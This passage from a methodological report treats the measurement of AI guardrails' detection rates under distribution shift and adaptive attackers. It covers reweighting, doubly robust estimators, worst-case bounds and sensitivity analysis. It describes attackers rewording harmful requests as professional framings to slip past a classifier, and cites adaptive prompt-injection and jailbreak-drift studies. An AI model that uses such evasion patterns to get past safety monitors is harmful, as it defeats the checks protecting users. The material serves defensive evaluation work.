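The bound is hard to use for guardrails as it stands. Two vendors' models may share no parameters, and a small change of wording can reverse a verdict, which makes L very large. A cruder version avoids both problems by assuming a limit on the share of attacks that change. In the example, 40% of attacks switched kind and the detection rates for the two kinds differ by 55 points, which gives the 22-point drop. If the evaluator knew that at most 10% would switch, f's detection rate would be at least 67.5% − 5.5% = 62%. If those attacks could also be reworded so that f never catches them, the minimum would be 58%.

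Nobody can look up such a limit in existing data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, since collecting one would mean deploying many models and observing the response to each. Researchers simulate the response instead. *Performative Risk Control* (2025), for instance, recalibrates a model step by step so that its risk stays controlled as the data change in response, and demonstrates the method on predictions of credit default. A similar procedure for setting a guardrail's threshold would be useful, but its guarantee would depend on an assumption about attackers.

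Vendors usually deal with changing attacks by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population's response is weak enough. Otherwise it may cycle forever, for example if attackers switch to direct requests whenever the vendor trains on framed ones, and back to framed requests whenever it trains on direct ones. A stable model is the best available for the traffic it produces, but another model might make fewer errors on the traffic it would produce.

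*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies this theory to guardrails. In its small simulation, a classifier and the attackers' prompts converge to a stable state. However, the attackers in the paper's equations gain by making malicious prompts easier to classify correctly, so the result is weak evidence about real attackers.

### Average and worst-case claims

An evaluator can respond to this uncertainty by changing the claim. An average claim gives the detection rate over a stated population, including its expected response to the guardrail. A worst-case claim gives the lowest detection rate that any attacker in a stated set can bring about:

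worst-case detection = the minimum, over attackers a in the set A, of P(f(X) = 1 | attacker a).

The average suits ordinary misuse, where many people make a few attempts each and the harm adds up. Across 10,000 such attacks, a drop in detection from 67.5% to 45.5% means 2,200 more missed attacks, while a rare, brilliant attack barely affects the total. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary users don't escalate much. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed a sample from 2.2 million chatbot conversations. In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant over time, even as the chatbots' answers became less toxic. Jailbreaks were also about as complex as normal conversations.

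This evidence suggests that casual misuse is a fairly stable target, but it doesn't show the same for every kind of attack. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt only if software rated the user's words as toxic, so a politely worded professional request would have counted as normal. Prompts can also change a lot in wording without becoming more complex. The researchers caution that advanced attackers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary users then copy.

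The worst case matters more when a few determined people are after something so harmful that one success is enough. An attacker who knows f's weakness will send only framed requests, and f will catch 40% of them. If the attacker makes five attempts with independent outcomes, f catches all five with probability 0.40⁵, or about 1%, so the attacker has about a 99% chance of getting at least one through. That chance falls to 60% if the bank closes the account after the first flagged prompt and the attacker can't open another. Neither figure depends much on the average detection rate over the bank's traffic.

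A worst-case claim therefore depends on the limits it places on attackers. Gilmer and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, which inputs the attacker can use, and whether the game between attacker and defender is repeated. The attacker's knowledge can range from the model's full internals to a limited number of its answers. If the claim covers attackers with no limits, minimum accuracy will probably be close to zero for any guardrail, and the claim won't help anyone choose between guardrails.

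If a guardrail misses prompts in a benchmark, that can refute a worst-case claim, because an attacker covered by the claim could send those prompts. But a good score can't establish the claim, because the benchmark may not include the worst prompt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that defences with good scores on fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive attackers. The adaptive tests used a smaller set of especially vulnerable cases, which probably exaggerates the gap.

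Some guarantees allow for adversaries but don't promise a minimum level of performance. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) compares a classifier that learns over many rounds with the best fixed classifier in hindsight, accounting for how people would have responded to the fixed one. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses which people the classifier faces. But it is relative, so if every fixed guardrail would have missed most attacks, a guardrail that meets the guarantee may miss most of them too.

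### What a dated series of samples can support

Labelled samples collected from the target at regular intervals show how well the guardrail worked against the attackers it faced, including any changes they had made in response to it by then. A single sample taken just after launch can't show how attackers respond, because they need time to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models of gradual adaptation, in which the next distribution depends on both the current distribution and the deployed model.

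Suppose that half of the attackers who will eventually switch to framed requests, and haven't yet done so, switch each month. The detection rate of f then changes as follows:

| Months after launch | Direct requests | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 48.3% |
| Eventually | 10% | 45.5% |

Each drop is half the previous one, so an evaluator with the first three figures could predict the final 45.5% if the pattern continued. With real samples, each figure would have a margin of error, and the prediction would be less precise than any of them.

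In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected a time-ordered set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, gradually enough to leave time to notice and correct the drift. A version retrained every week on its own verdicts caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%.

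However, the series is partly simulated. The researchers created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly from 76 prompts on one website, according to users' votes, and combining them with different harmful requests. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The rise in misses therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks are popular, and it could be faster if attackers responded to the detector.

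Gradual drift in the past also doesn't rule out a sudden change. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two types of automatically generated attack that were absent from the series. It caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, counting only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a language model. An evaluator who had extended the earlier trend by a month would have predicted almost perfect detection.

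A series also depends on the guardrail that was in place when the samples were collected. If a vendor retrains every week, the figures reflect the weekly retraining and can't be attributed to any one version. If a bank replaces f with g on a known date, the samples from before and after provide rare evidence about two points on the distribution map. Other things may have changed in the same month, so the comparison is more convincing if a similar product kept f throughout and its attacks stayed the same.

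## How can an evaluator estimate, test and bound accuracy on the target?

An evaluator who needs a detection rate for attacks on a particular product can work in seven steps: define the target, list the error modifiers, check overlap, estimate the rate, test the estimate, bound what remains unknown, and report the result with its assumptions. The order matters because each step limits the next; for example, gaps in overlap determine how much of the target the estimate covers.

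### Describing the source and the target

Reynolds describes a study by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions of the evaluation, the outcome recorded and the period. For a bank's assistant, the two descriptions might look like this:

| Field | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The guardrail with the vendor's instruction template and threshold | The same guardrail with the bank's template and threshold |
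| Population | 1,000 published attacks in English | Harmful prompts that the public sends to the assistant in English |
| Conditions | One prompt at a time | Conversations of several turns |
| Outcome | A flag on a prompt that the benchmark's policy calls harmful | A flag on a prompt that the bank's policy calls harmful |
| Period | Attacks from 2025 | January to June 2027 |

Where two fields differ, Reynolds requires separate evidence that the result carries across the difference. The object and the outcome are easy to match, since the evaluator can rerun the benchmark on the bank's exact installation and relabel the prompts under the bank's policy. Placing the attacks inside longer conversations would bring the conditions closer, and reweighting adjusts for the difference in population. The period will differ whatever the evaluator does. The evaluator can forecast the 2027 mix, but as Mukundan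 and colleagues point out, future users need not follow a specified distribution.

The outcome field also matters when someone combines two results. Suppose the guardrail misses 43.5% of attacks, and the language model behind it refuses 90% of all attacks. The share of attacks that get a harmful answer is 43.5% times 10%, or 4.35%, only if the model refuses attacks equally often whether or not the guardrail catches them. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the guardrail, the share is 10%. Reynolds gives a similar example about lawyers who review AI-written drafts, in which both studies are sound but the combined prediction is wrong.

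To list the error modifiers, the evaluator compares detection rates across the features that the benchmark records, then adds any others that experts suspect. The comparison requires results for individual prompts, or at least for each kind of prompt. In the earlier example, a bank that knows only the 84% average can't calculate the 56.5% for its own mix. The list also has to be short, because each added modifier divides the attacks into smaller strata. If 1,000 attacks fall into 60 strata, each has about 17, and a detection rate of 50% in one of them has a margin of error of 24 percentage points.

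To check overlap, an evaluator looks for kinds of target prompt that the benchmark could not have included. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) calls the rest of the target the "transportable population" and shows that estimates made after trimming the non-overlapping part apply only to that population. Its boundary doesn't depend on what the evaluator recorded. If a benchmark excludes an attack family, that family stays outside the transportable population even if the evaluator deletes the family column from the spreadsheet and can no longer see the gap.

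### Three estimators

Let D be 1 if the guardrail flags a harmful prompt and 0 if it passes it. Let ĥ(z) be the estimated detection rate for benchmark attacks of kind z, and ŵ(z) the estimated weight for that kind. Morrison and colleagues compare three estimators, which for detection rates are:

- **Outcome model:** the average of ĥ(Z) over the target's attacks.
- **Weighting:** the average of ŵ(Z) × D over the benchmark's attacks.
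- **Doubly robust:** the average of ĥ(Z) over the target's attacks, plus the average of ŵ(Z) × [D − ĥ(Z)] over the benchmark's attacks.

The first two estimators follow from the two identification formulas. The doubly robust estimator corrects the outcome model's estimate using that model's errors on the benchmark, weighted so that the benchmark resembles the target. With enough data, its estimate is close to the true value if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

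The earlier benchmark illustrates this. The guardrail detects 95% of its 800 direct requests and 40% of its 200 professionally framed ones, and their weights are 0.375 and 3.5. Suppose a poor outcome model ignores framing and predicts 84% for every attack. It is then 11 points too low for direct requests and 44 points too high for framed ones. The weighted correction is 0.30 × 11 − 0.70 × 44 = −27.5 points, which brings 84% down to 56.5%. In the table, the wrong weights treat every attack equally:

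| Outcome model | Weights | Outcome-model estimate | Weighting estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 84% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 56.5% | 84% | 56.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84% | 84% | 84% |

An evaluator hardly needs this protection with two kinds of attack. It becomes valuable when the covariates are embeddings and the evaluator has to use machine learning to estimate both parts, because neither estimate will be exactly right. Morrison and colleagues show that the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

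Double robustness does not protect against a missing covariate. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that an estimator can adjust only for what the text representation contains. If source and target differ in something else that affects the errors, the doubly robust estimate may be wrong even with perfect models of everything recorded.

For next year's attacks, the evaluator also has to assume the target's mix, so it makes sense to try several. If framed requests could make up anywhere from 50% to 90% of attacks, the estimated detection rate ranges from 67.5% down to 45.5%, falling 5.5 percentage points for every additional ten points of framed requests.

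### A trial of the method on people's ratings

Guerdan and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on the ratings problem described earlier, in which the available ratings come from the wrong mix of people and conversations. Because some raters also drop out before finishing, the method assumes more than exchangeability and overlap. It also assumes that every source item has some chance of receiving a completed rating, and that dropout depends only on the recorded characteristics of the rater and the content.

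To help predict human ratings, they added "persona" ratings, which a language model gives while playing a person of a stated age, race, gender and education. The estimator treats these ratings as another covariate and corrects for their errors, so they don't have to be accurate.

The researchers needed data for which they knew the right answer. They built one dataset entirely by simulation and two from real chatbot conversations. For the PRISM dataset, the source was conversations in which users had been steered towards controversial topics, the target was unguided conversations, and GPT-5's ratings stood in for people's. The DICES dataset had 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. They then varied the distance between source and target, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, with 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval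 contained the true target average:

| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw source average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome model | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights built in two parts | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ only in how they obtain the weights. The usual approach estimates the shift between populations and the chance of a completed rating separately, then divides one by the other, which multiplies their errors. It is better to train a model to estimate the ratio directly. Weighting alone did worst on PRISM, missing the true average by 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 points for the raw average and 0.5 for the best method.

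The best method maintained its intended coverage when the populations differed moderately and the persona ratings were good. On both conversation datasets, it reached that coverage when artificial persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with human ratings. GPT-5's actual ratings on DICES had a correlation of 0.43, although several real models gave coverage close to that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

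### How much data the weights leave

Weighting reduces the benchmark's effective sample size from 1,000 attacks to about 390, as found earlier. The raw score of 84% has a margin of error of 2.3 points, and the weighted estimate of 56.5% has one of about 5. Nearly all of the weighted estimate's margin comes from the 200 framed requests, which represent 70% of the target. Adding 1,000 direct requests would leave that margin almost unchanged, while adding 200 framed requests would cut it to 3.4 points. An evaluator who can pay for more prompts should therefore choose the kinds with the largest weights.

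Instead of weighting, an evaluator can discard benchmark prompts at random until the remainder has the target's mix. Standard tests then work on the remaining prompts, but here those would be all 200 framed requests and only about 86 of the 800 direct ones. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for setting thresholds, including in a simulated fraud detection task. Almeida and colleagues found that weighting wasted less data and so allowed fewer missed frauds for the same limit on false alarms.

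They also identify an error that can occur when estimating the false alarm rate. If the benchmark and a bank's traffic have different shares of harmful prompts, weights that match the benchmark's whole mix of prompts to the traffic don't average 1 among the benign prompts. With a benchmark that is 60% benign and traffic that is 98% benign, a false alarm rate of 5% would be estimated as 8.2%. Dividing by the sum of the benign prompts' weights, instead of by the number of benign prompts, corrects this.

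### Tests that can fail

An evaluator can't test exchangeability between a benchmark and future attacks today, but can check some of its consequences. If each kind of attack is equally easy to detect in every benchmark and in the target, a guardrail must have the same detection rate for that kind in every benchmark. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) derives the equivalent test for clinical trials, in which patients with the same covariates must show the same average effect in every trial. A disagreement shows that at least one assumption is false, but the test can't prove the assumptions true.

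An evaluator can predict a guardrail's result on one benchmark from its results on others. Suppose the guardrail detects 95% of direct requests and 40% of framed requests on the first benchmark. On a second benchmark with 200 of each, its predicted overall detection rate is 67.5%. The guardrail catches 188 of the direct requests and 48 of the framed ones, or 59% overall. The prediction is 8.5 points too high, and sampling error accounts for only about 5 of those points. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the framed requests, where the guardrail catches 24% rather than 40%, so the evaluator should look for an unrecorded feature that makes the second benchmark's framed requests harder.

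The comparison has to cover each kind of attack separately. If the guardrail had caught 160 direct and 110 framed requests, the overall rate would have been exactly 67.5%, even though the predicted rate for each kind was wrong by 15 points. With 20 kinds, however, about one comparison will fail by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

A failed test doesn't reveal the cause of the failure. *Randomized trials and their observational emulations* (2022) describes the same difficulty when a trial and an observational study of the same treatment disagree, because the observational study may be biased or the trial's participants may be unusual. Two guardrail benchmarks may disagree because an error modifier wasn't recorded, one benchmark is contaminated, or their harm policies differ. Relabelling both under one policy and collecting fresh prompts from both sources would help separate these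 explanations.

To test the claim about next year more directly, the evaluator could use attacks from 2025 to predict a frozen guardrail's detection rate on attacks from 2026. *Probability-Feasible Historical Transport* (2026), which studies the effects of policies, recommends a similar check on a period before the policy could have had any effect. It treats failing the check as strong evidence against relying on the assumption, and passing as weaker support because the check concerns a different date. For guardrails, passing is even weaker support if attackers begin to adapt only after launch.

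### A labelled sample from the target

Once the product is running, the evaluator can draw prompts at random from its traffic, label them and calculate the detection rate directly. These are the 95% limits on the true rate for two sample sizes:

| Result in the sample | 100 attacks | 400 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% detected | 40% to 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 90% detected | 82% to 95% | 87% to 93% |
| All detected | At least 97% | At least 99.25% |

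The last row uses the rule of three. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. With no misses in 100 attacks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3%. This bound applies only to the population from which the attacks were sampled.

A sample of 100 is small for testing a transported estimate. In the earlier example where length was an unrecorded error modifier, the estimate was 56.5% and the true rate was 45.3%. A comparison with 100 labelled target attacks would detect that error only about half the time, while a comparison with 400 would detect it about nine times in ten.

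Finding the attacks takes the most work. If 2% of prompts are harmful, the evaluator has to label about 5,000 to find 100 attacks. Labelling only the prompts that the guardrail flagged would take less work, but it would reveal none of the misses. User complaints and security reports are poor substitutes because they describe only the attacks that somebody noticed.

If the bank already knows the harmful share of its traffic, π*, it can rearrange the earlier formula for that share and make a rougher check without labelling individual attacks:

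detection rate = [share flagged − (1 − π*) × false alarm rate] / π*.

If a guardrail flags 9% of traffic, 10% of traffic is harmful and the false alarm rate is 5%, the detection rate is 45%. But this result is very sensitive to its inputs. If the false alarm rate is 4% instead, the detection rate is 54%.

A random sample of adequate size makes transport unnecessary for the period it covers. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local study supports a narrow claim on its own and does not confirm the benchmark's broader one. A bank that wants to know how well its guardrail worked last month can ignore the benchmark if 400 labelled attacks give a precise enough answer. It still needs transport to predict next year's accuracy, compare a guardrail it hasn't installed or estimate detection for a kind of attack too rare to appear in the sample.

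### Bounds for attacks the benchmark lacks

When part of the target has no counterpart in the benchmark and nobody can sample it yet, the evaluator can still calculate a range for accuracy. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) does this for treatment effects. It estimates the effect for people with adequate overlap, then combines that estimate with the best and worst possible results for everyone else.

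Suppose the 56.5% estimate covers 75% of the target's attacks, and the other 25% belong to a family that the benchmark lacks. The guardrail may miss all of that family or catch all of it:

- **Lowest rate:** 0.75 × 56.5% + 0.25 × 0% = 42.4%
- **Highest rate:** 0.75 × 56.5% + 0.25 × 100% = 67.4%

The range is 25 points wide because the benchmark doesn't cover 25% of the target, and a larger benchmark of the same kind would not narrow it. Sampling error in the 56.5% estimate widens the range to between about 39% and 71%.

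Such a range can settle some claims but not others. Leaving sampling error aside, the guardrail can't meet a 70% minimum even if it catches every attack in the missing family, and it meets a 40% minimum even if it catches none. The range doesn't show whether it meets a 50% minimum. To guarantee 50%, the uncovered share would have to be below 11.5%. That share is uncertain for future attacks, and it may grow if attackers look for whatever the guardrail misses.

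Even a small sample of attacks from the missing family narrows the range a lot. If the evaluator obtains 100 of them and the guardrail catches 20, the estimate for the whole target becomes 0.75 × 56.5% + 0.25 × 20% = 47.4%, with a margin of error of about four points. An expert could also narrow the range by arguing that the missing family is at least as hard to detect as framed requests. If the expert is right, the rate for the whole target would be at most 52.4%.

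### How large a departure would overturn the claim?

The bounds above still assume exchangeability for the attacks that the benchmark covers. Sensitivity analysis relaxes this by asking how different the target could be within each stratum before the conclusion changed. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, describe the difference with a single parameter, η. Their model changes the distribution of labels, but the same formula works for detections:

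odds of detection in the target = e^η × odds of detection in the benchmark.

If η is 0, exchangeability holds. If it is negative, the guardrail does worse in the target on every kind of attack. Halving the odds of detection for every kind of attack lowers the 56.5% estimate to 44.6%. A claim that the guardrail detects at least half of attacks fails once these odds fall by about 31%. Detection of framed requests would then fall from 40% to 32%, a fairly small change.

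An evaluator can't estimate η without outcomes from the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing a range for η based on how common the outcome could plausibly be in the target. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) uses a similar model to transport the detection rates of medical tests from several studies, and draws on the known frequency of the disease in the target. A bank that knows what share of its prompts is harmful can use that share in the same way when the doubt concerns the labels.

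Each value of η gives one estimate, as *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) observes of such models, while other methods give a range. Asiaee and colleagues use a parameter Λ that limits how far the probability of any outcome can differ between a trial and its target population. For a guardrail, Λ = 2 means that within each kind of attack, the shares detected and missed can each be at most twice and at least half of what they were on the benchmark. The running example gives these limits:

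| Λ | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.25 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 1.5 | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 78.3% |

Asiaee and colleagues recommend reporting the tipping point. For a trial, this is the smallest Λ at which the treatment might have no effect. For a guardrail, it is the smallest Λ at which the detection rate might fall below the claimed minimum. If the claimed minimum is 50%, the tipping point is about 1.28.

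To judge whether 1.28 is large, the evaluator can compare it with the effect of a feature that the benchmark does record. In the earlier example, the guardrail caught 60% of short framed requests and 20% of long ones, a threefold difference from length alone. The claim is fragile because an unrecorded feature half as influential could overturn it. When 90% of the target's framed requests were long, the departure had a Λ of 1.67, and the true detection rate was below 50%. Asiaee and colleagues regard such comparisons as a rough guide, because estimates of how far two outcome distributions differ can be noisy in small samples.

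Their simulations also show why an ordinary confidence interval can't replace the bounds. When an unrecorded variable differed between trial and target, intervals that allowed only for sampling error contained the true effect about 70% of the time. Larger trials made these intervals narrower and less likely to contain the true effect. The bounds with Λ = 2 always contained it but were more than three times as wide.

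An evaluator can combine both kinds of uncertainty. If the benchmark covers 75% of the target and Λ is at most 1.25 within the covered part, the detection rate lies between about 38% and 73%, before accounting for sampling error.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A report should give the five fields for source and target, the detection rate and weight for each kind of attack, the effective sample size, the uncovered share, the tipping point and the results of any tests, including those that failed. Reynolds advises against merging such findings into one score for how well a benchmark generalises, and would instead mark each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved. The evidence available limits which claims an evaluator can support:

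| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results only | A detection rate for other attacks that the same selection process would produce |
| Benchmark results by kind and the target's mix | An estimate for the target, if each kind is equally easy to detect there |
| The same, with some kinds missing from the benchmark | A range at least as wide as the missing share |
| The same, with a justified limit on Λ | A range that allows for some failure of exchangeability |
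| Benchmarks that predict each other's results by kind | No new estimate, but some support for exchangeability |
| A random labelled sample from the target | A detection rate for the period sampled, without transport |
| Benchmark results and no defensible target mix | No detection rate for the target |
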